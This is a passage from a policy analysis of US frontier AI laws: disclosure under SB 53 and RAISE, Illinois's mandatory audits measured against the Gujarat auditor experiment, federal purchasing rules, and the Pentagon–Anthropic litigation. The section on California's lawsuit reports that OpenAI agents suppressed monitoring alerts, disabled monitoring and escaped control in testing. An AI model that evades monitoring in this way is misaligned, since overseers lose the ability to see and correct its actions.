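Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger law a year earlier. That bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safeguards before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. Penalties for harm could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the cost threshold.

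Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic uses, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. That argument does not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since SB 53 also targets the largest models and adds a revenue test that narrows it further. Newsom had also asked for rules with a firmer basis in evidence, and SB 53 partly follows the recommendations of an expert report he commissioned.

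CSIS offers a more political explanation. It compared SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine frameworks ask developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. Provisions that went further were often dropped. No newer state bill in the comparison requires a full shutdown capability, and RAISE lost a ban on releasing high-risk models. CSIS attributes such losses to industry opposition and notes that the remaining duties resemble what companies already do. After SB 53 became law, New York and Massachusetts brought their legislation closer to it.

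That account fits the drafting history, but nine documents that borrowed from one another provide few independent cases, and Illinois has since enacted mandatory outside audits. California's record also suggests that legislators' votes were not the main obstacle. An Assembly committee approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. Amendments then removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In New York, both houses had passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million before Hochul negotiated a weaker version. Industry was also divided. Anthropic backed SB 53 because it avoided SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates", while several business associations still opposed it or asked for more changes.

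### The case for disclosure first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned, made the main argument for starting with disclosure. Developers know far more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, so a legislature that prescribes precautions may choose the wrong ones. If it requires disclosure and incident reports first, it can use what it learns to write better rules later. The report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. If the tobacco companies had published their own research earlier, it could have informed policy long before outsiders proved the link.

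The report described its approach as "trust but verify", and recommended outside evaluation and legal protection for evaluators alongside disclosure. SB 53 and RAISE adopted much less of the verification than of the disclosure. They require developers to say how far they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by saying it used none. The report also warned that early policy choices are hard to reverse, which is a reason to act early but also means a weak first law may last.

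Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would counter commercial pressure to weaken safety practices. Many large developers already published safety frameworks, but a company might cut back on testing and disclosure if its rivals did. A legal duty removes that temptation for all of them. On this view, SB 53 can be worth having even if it changes nothing at first, because it prevents a later decline. That benefit would be hard to measure, since nobody can observe how much the companies would have disclosed without the law.

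### How disclosure could change conduct

Disclosure changes a company's conduct when the company publishes a fact, someone with leverage over the company acts on it, and the company responds by changing what it does. Restaurant hygiene grades are a simple example. An inspector grades the restaurant, the restaurant posts the grade by the door, diners avoid places with bad grades, and the owner cleans the kitchen to win them back. This works because the inspector is independent, anyone can understand the grade, and the diners are the people who would fall ill.

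Frontier AI lacks most of these advantages. Developers run the tests, choose what to summarise and write the summary. Outsiders can experiment with a released model, but they usually cannot test it without its safeguards or see how a company uses unreleased models. Readers may not know whether a test was careful or superficial. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, system cards vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than they are. A developer that tests thoroughly and reports what it finds may look worse than one that hardly tests.

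Customers have little reason to act on these disclosures. Someone who uses a model to write software wants it to work well and cheaply, while the harm from an escaped agent or a biological weapon would fall mostly on other people. Investors may care more if they expect lawsuits or regulation. Employees, journalists, legislators and prosecutors probably have the strongest reason to act, and they can push for enforcement or new rules rather than switch products.

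Specialist organisations can make companies' disclosures easier to use by grading them. CSIS cites several such ratings from before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, which rates risk management, gave its best performer 34%. Disclosure let outsiders make these comparisons, but the ratings rest mostly on the companies' own documents.

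### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers reveal. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition added companies and changed the indicators, so the drop does not mean that each company became that much more secretive. This edition came out in December 2025, so it describes disclosure just before SB 53 applied. The index measures openness, not safety, and many of its indicators, such as those on training data, fall outside what SB 53 requires.

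New York City has enforced an older disclosure law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (under 5%) and notices for 13. The law applies only if an algorithm substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The investigators therefore could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law or had no duty to publish.

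The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's complaint line also failed to direct three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring algorithms to the right place. The gap in cases found suggests that much of a disclosure law's effect depends on whether anyone with expertise reads the disclosures.

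Frontier developers will probably publish more than New York's employers did. There are only a few of them, they have large legal departments and many people watch them, so a missing framework would be obvious. But the quality of what they publish is much harder to judge, and California's enforcers will also need expertise to do it. Attorney General Rob Bonta seems to have recognised this. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

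### From disclosure to a lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that his complaint quoted OpenAI's own publications, including its October admission that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. In this case, an official with leverage read what OpenAI had disclosed and acted on it. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards, but it is unclear how much of that was a response to the state.

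SB 53 may have had little to do with the attack becoming public or with the lawsuit. The law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, and Hugging Face could have made it public anyway. The lawsuit's main claims, as news reports describe them, are public nuisance and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, both older and broader than SB 53, although a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim of unlawful business practice. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. He also wants a court to order secure test environments and better monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

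The case also shows that officials may learn little from published material. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. No court has yet tested the allegations.

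### A mandate that the developer writes

SB 53 and RAISE require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. This partly addresses critics' objection that disclosure laws let a company publish an honest account of poor precautions and carry on as before. If a developer violates its framework, the Attorney General can seek the same penalty as for failing to publish it. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

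The duty to comply with the framework goes beyond disclosure because it is a mandate backed by a fine, but the company decides what the mandate requires. The laws list subjects that the framework must cover without setting a minimum standard for any of them. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these subjects, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" them, so New York's enforcers may have a better case against a vague framework. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

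This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break and so carry less legal risk. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework, which it had written and could revise. It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied.

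Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also set their own limits for acceptable risk, but the Commission can decide that a provider's measures fall short of the AI Act. California's Attorney General cannot use SB 53 to challenge a framework as too weak if it covers the required subjects and the company follows it. The duty to follow the framework therefore adds very little unless the developer has already made precise promises.

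### Placing the laws on the four dimensions

Both laws rate medium on coerciveness, like the labelling requirements in Salamon's table. They compel publication but leave most decisions about safety to the developer. The fines put little pressure on these companies. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer, while the EU can fine a company 3%. New York's ban on operating without a registration is more coercive, but a company can comply by filing a form and paying its share of the office's costs.

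The two laws also rate medium on directness. Developers produce the information and outsiders do much of the reading, but state officials review incident reports and bring cases themselves.

SB 53 rates medium on automaticity because California relies on its existing emergency office, Attorney General and courts. RAISE rates closer to low because New York is setting up a special office with the power to write rules. Visibility is low for both laws because developers bear most of the cost. New York also charges large developers for the office's operating expenses, which gives legislators even less reason to debate the cost in the annual budget.

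Under Salamon's framework, disclosure laws should achieve less than a duty to act but be more efficient. The efficiency prediction is plausible because several developers already wrote the required documents and can reuse them. The quarterly reports and million-dollar fines for paperwork errors that business groups complained about are modest burdens next to SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirements. The evidence from New York City only loosely supports the prediction about effectiveness, since that law failed partly because employers could decide that it did not apply to them.

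Starting in January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the critical incidents that developers report. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so legislators will be able to see whether companies are reporting any incidents, but customers and investors will not learn which developers had them.

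## Illinois's SB 315 and required outside audits

California and New York require developers to publish an account of their safety practices, but neither state requires an independent check of it. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which repeats most of the duties in California's SB 53 and adds a compulsory annual outside audit. The White House Accord also provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

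The audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California came close to requiring audits twice, in the vetoed SB 1047 and in an early version of SB 53, while New York's RAISE Act requires only a description of any outside evaluation. Developers already had to write most of the same documents for California when Illinois acted, so the audit was the main new burden. That may have made SB 315 easier to pass.

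### What the audit covers

The duty applies to large frontier developers, which SB 315 defines by the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well into 2028 or later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's main section. That section contains the duties SB 315 takes from SB 53 on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal use and misleading statements. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority.

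The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. The auditor can ask for the test records and report any model that was not tested. If the company promises only to consider such tests, it may pass after considering them and running none. Companies therefore still have the incentive, already present under SB 53, to keep their promises vague.

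The developer chooses the auditor. The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but no state body approves them. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

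Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

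A developer that skips the audit risks penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same maximums as under RAISE. These limits also apply if the developer breaks its own framework, so an auditor's findings could help the Attorney General bring a case. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless or dishonest work.

### Why an auditor may be lenient

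Required audits add a second layer to the principal-agent problem that Salamon saw in indirect tools. The state needs an auditor because the developer knows far more about its own compliance, but the auditor is also an agent whose work the state cannot easily observe, and the auditor's customer is the company under audit. This can produce lenient reports without anyone paying a bribe:

1. A critical report embarrasses the developer and may help the state to fine it, so the developer has reason to prefer an auditor it expects to be mild.
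2. The developer can hire a different auditor next year, so a strict auditor risks losing the client.
3. Other developers notice which auditors are strict, and a reputation for leniency brings in business.
4. Careful work is expensive. An auditor who expects to give a favourable report anyway can win the contract by doing less and charging less.
5. The state receives a favourable report and cannot tell whether the company was careful or the auditor was not.

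An auditor has a financial reason to be lenient if G > p × L, where G is the gain from leniency (future fees kept and work avoided), p is the chance that someone detects it, and L is the auditor's loss if they do. If G is $2 million and p is 0.1, L would have to exceed $20 million to make leniency unprofitable. SB 315's ban on result-based payment removes one part of G, a bonus for a clean report, but not the prospect of being rehired. Detection is unlikely because nobody has to repeat the audit, and L is mostly damage to the auditor's reputation.

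That damage could be large, since journalists and researchers watch frontier developers closely. But an auditor could also lose much of its income by upsetting one developer, because there are so few of them.

Four design choices change this calculation. Random assignment of auditors and payment from a common fund reduce G, because the audited company can no longer reward leniency with more work. Repeat checks by someone else raise p, and liability for false reports or the loss of a licence raises L.

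Independence is hard to secure even with a non-profit evaluator. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This shows how much an investigator can depend on the company it is investigating for resources, though it is not evidence that METR was lenient. SB 315 does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free credits would count.

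### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these design choices comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The scheme had safeguards that SB 315 lacks. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

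Everyone involved still thought the reports were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

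The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
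- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine matter in smoke), but repeat checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

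J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which the four economists belong, reports that the plants' emissions also fell by 28%, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither officials nor auditors any say in who audits whom.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could still pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, but repeat checks found only 14% there.

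### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. The first, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations must show that they can assess an AI system's risks, which goes further than checking compliance. The company being assessed may pay them market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

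If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed the standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have made certificates valuable in court and given developers a reason to seek lenient certifiers.

The second law sets rules of conduct for auditors. From January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out audits of an AI system's compliance with state law must register. Registered auditors may not review their own work, or assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. They must state what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. The public and the auditors' employees can report misconduct. An earlier version barred auditors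 from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

AB 1405 probably does not cover Illinois's audits, because auditors register by listing the California laws they work under. Illinois's first audits are also due a year before the registry opens. A developer could choose a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, but SB 315 does not require this.

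| Design choice | Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | yes | no, developer chooses | no, company chooses |
| Payment from a common fund | yes, at a flat rate at first | no, developer pays | no, company may pay |
| Repeat checks | 20% of readings | none required | none required; public can report misconduct |
| Consequences for bad auditors | lower pay in year two; possible loss of certification | none in the act | loss of registration or designation; referral to the Attorney General |

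### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is almost the same as in Gujarat, since developers will choose and pay their auditors as the plants there did. But the auditors' findings will be harder to check. A second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit, while two honest auditors could disagree on whether a company has "substantially complied" with a framework it wrote itself. Standards are so unsettled that AB 1405 requires auditors to follow them only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Without an agreed right answer, a state cannot pay auditors for accuracy as the Gujarat trial did.

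Repeat checks by a second team could still work for narrower facts, such as whether a company ran a promised test before release or who had access to the model's weights.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do routine sampling. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier developer, and some will have worked for the company they would audit. Developers would also object to opening their most sensitive systems to an auditor they had not vetted. A state could draw from a short approved list instead, which would still take the final choice away from the developer.

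A common fund would be the easiest of the four to copy. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the act. It could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditor itself.

Even truthful audits might change less in AI than they did in Gujarat. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so a truthful report could threaten a plant's survival. SB 315's fines are too small to threaten the survival of a large frontier developer.

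### Placing required audits on the four dimensions

The audit duty rates high on coerciveness because a large developer cannot legally replace the audit with a fee or its own review. A low fine weakens the duty in practice, since a thorough audit might cost more than the penalty for skipping the first one. The rest of SB 315 is closer to SB 53's medium rating. Directness is low because a private firm hired by the developer does the checking, and the state normally sees only a redacted result.

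Automaticity is medium because Illinois relies partly on its existing emergency agency and Attorney General and partly on a market for frontier safety audits. That market barely exists, which is why California is building an administration to support one. Visibility is low in Illinois because developers pay for both the audits and the state's costs. California's registry will be slightly more visible because legislators must appropriate the fees that fund it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

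Salamon's framework links high coerciveness and low directness to opposite effects on effectiveness, but it links both to difficult management. Illinois must enforce a duty on powerful companies through auditors it does not choose, pay or instruct. Gujarat combined coercion and indirectness in the same way for more than a decade, and its regulator considered the audit reports useless for enforcement. The reports improved when the plants lost control over who audited them and who paid, and someone else began checking the auditors' work. Those changes made the scheme more direct, even though private firms still carried out the audits.

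## United States federal purchasing rules for AI

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers by law. In Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025, President Trump expressed reluctance to regulate how privately sold AI models work but restricted which models federal agencies may buy. A developer that dislikes a purchasing condition can leave its product unchanged and sell to other customers, but could not avoid a law that covers everyone by doing so. Such conditions can therefore change the industry only if developers want the government's business enough to comply and agencies check what they buy.

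### How a condition reaches a developer

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. In a solicitation, the agency describes what it needs and asks vendors to show that their products meet its conditions. The winner signs a contract that makes those conditions binding. The vendor then submits documents or test results, and agency staff decide whether they are good enough. If the product falls short, the agency can ask for a correction, end the contract or, in the most serious cases, exclude the vendor from other government work.

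The contract binds the company that signs it, which is often not the developer. Agencies commonly get models through resellers or as part of a larger software product. A reseller can promise that a model is unbiased, but it cannot retrain the model and may know little about how the developer trained it. In its guidance on carrying out Trump's order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) acknowledged that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

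### What Executive Order 14319 asks of vendors

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

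Trump's examples included an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers in images. That is a clear factual error, but most political questions are harder to judge. A neutrality rule that names only one side's ideas as dogma also gives vendors a reason to guess what the current administration will dislike. OMB left out the reference to DEI when it restated the principle.

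OMB issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. From that day, agencies had to include the principles in every new solicitation for a language model, whatever its planned use. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB renews them.

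Every solicitation must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency may request more information if its planned use calls for it, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user input), a description of what the vendor's filters block, the results of bias tests, and an account of any training done abroad. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, such as California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible.

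OMB promised sample terms from the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, but it did not write a standard clause for all agencies to use. The wording may therefore differ between contracts.

A vendor is unlikely to lose its contract over a single slanted answer, because the agency must first identify a violation and give the vendor a reasonable time to fix it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and the order requires the vendor to pay the cost of removing the model. To make termination easier to defend, OMB tells agencies to state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment.

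### Can documents show that a model is neutral?

Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem because neither principle comes with a pass-or-fail test for models. Frontier developers also publish most of the minimum documents already, so an agency that asks for nothing more will learn little beyond what is on the developer's website.

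The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 research papers to examine how far such prompts control a model's behaviour, and found contradictory claims. In some studies, writing values into the prompt made unsafe answers less common. In others, models did not reliably follow the values in their prompts, or became more biased because of them. Neumann and colleagues warn that regulating a prompt's text does not necessarily regulate the model's behaviour, and can create a false sense of control.

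A vendor could show an agency a prompt that tells the model to treat both main political parties alike. The model might still favour one because of its training, and the agency could not detect this by reading the prompt. It would learn more by asking the model matched questions that differ only in the party they mention and comparing the answers. OMB allows agencies to request the results of such tests but does not require them to run their own. The only evidence in the scheme that does not depend on the vendor is reports from staff who use the model.

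### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

OMB's instructions do not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. The largest dispute over federal purchasing terms, between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), arose in this exempt area.

The department started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. Two months later, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal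 autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted the military's authority over operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". The department feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. That is a reasonable concern for any army that depends on a supplier's software. Anthropic's concern is also reasonable, because allowing any "lawful" use leaves the limits to laws that mostly predate these systems.

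On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, finding that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

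An ordinary termination would have ended only the $200 million contract. The designation also affected Anthropic's sales to other companies that work for the Pentagon.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | federal district court in Northern California | federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
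| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What conduct counts | sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Ruling | struck down the designation, 27 August 2026 | upheld the designation by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that a company enforcing contract terms in good faith is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that the department violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

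The D.C. Circuit's majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute before her, but found the other statute broader. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude.

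On free speech, the two courts interpreted the events differently. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department acted because of the contract dispute, since it had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off customers who do not pay.

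The majority's reading could also affect safety measures. Developers routinely train models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, which restricts what a model will do in the same way as Anthropic's two bans do. The Pentagon has not objected to such refusals, and before acting against them it would still have to find a significant risk and conclude that no less intrusive remedy was available. But a developer that sells to the military now has some reason to avoid restrictions that a future secretary might dislike.

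On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and right of reply that the law provides. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes the ruling, the Pentagon may keep excluding Anthropic from its own work. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

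### Can the government steer the market as a buyer?

Some scholars and campaigners hope that public buyers can change which AI products companies make. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) connects this hope with earlier purchasing programmes that favoured minority-owned businesses or sustainable products. Those programmes could work partly because public bodies buy a large share of some goods.

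Frontier AI is different because private customers dominate the market. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in one year, the payment would have equaled 1% of $20 billion in annual revenue, and the largest developers now earn more than that. Total federal spending on frontier models is hard to establish, partly because agencies buy many of them through resellers or as part of other products.

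A developer that faces a purchasing condition can change its product for everyone, make a separate government version or give up the sales. Its choice depends on three amounts:

- P, the profit from selling to the government and to contractors that must meet the same condition;
- A, the cost of changing the product for all customers, including any commercial sales this loses;
- V, the cost of making and maintaining a separate version.

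A developer that cares only about profit compares A, V and P. It changes the product for everyone if A is the smallest, makes a separate government version if V is the smallest, and stops selling to the government if P is the smallest. For example, if P is $50 million, A is $10 million and V is $30 million, every customer gets the change. If commercial customers dislike the change and A rises to $80 million, the developer makes a government version instead. If V then rises to $60 million, it stops selling to the government.

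By this reasoning, most of Executive Order 14319 should have little effect on commercial models. Developers already write the required documents. V is low for the neutrality principle because developers can change a system prompt for one customer at very little cost. Truth-seeking depends more on training, and a separately trained government model would be expensive, so a strict truth-seeking condition could affect the models sold to all customers. But commercial customers also want accurate answers, so developers already have a strong reason to provide them.

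Anthropic's experience also fits this pattern, except for its last two restrictions. Its March 2025 usage policy was a separate version of its terms for government, and the company was willing to loosen it considerably. Amodei described the objection to lifting those two restrictions as a matter of conscience, which a larger contract would not necessarily overcome.

The designation then tested the effect of a harsher penalty for refusal. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. If that means at least $2 billion, the loss is at least ten times the value of the contract. The figure comes from a party to the lawsuit, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The loss and the higher valuation can both be real if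 Anthropic would otherwise have grown even faster.

Much of the damage could come from contractors' caution. The ban applies to them through clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. The clause forbids the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". A weapons manufacturer may not know whether that includes accounting software that contains Claude, or an assistant shared by all its engineers. National Law Review expects some contractors to avoid the question by dropping Anthropic's products entirely, which would extend a Pentagon condition to purely commercial work.

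Excluding a developer can therefore put far more pressure on it than the government's own spending would suggest. So far, that pressure has not made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. It may have made other developers more willing to accept them, but their private negotiations are difficult to observe. The Pentagon also used its leverage to try to loosen a developer's restrictions, whereas most advocates of purchasing conditions want to tighten them. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers is closer to what those advocates want.

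### Purchases that avoid the usual checks

A purchasing condition does nothing if the buyer skips the process that applies it. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who handle technology or purchasing in seven American cities. A full purchase there involved a solicitation, scoring by a committee and a negotiated contract. Many AI tools arrived by other routes:

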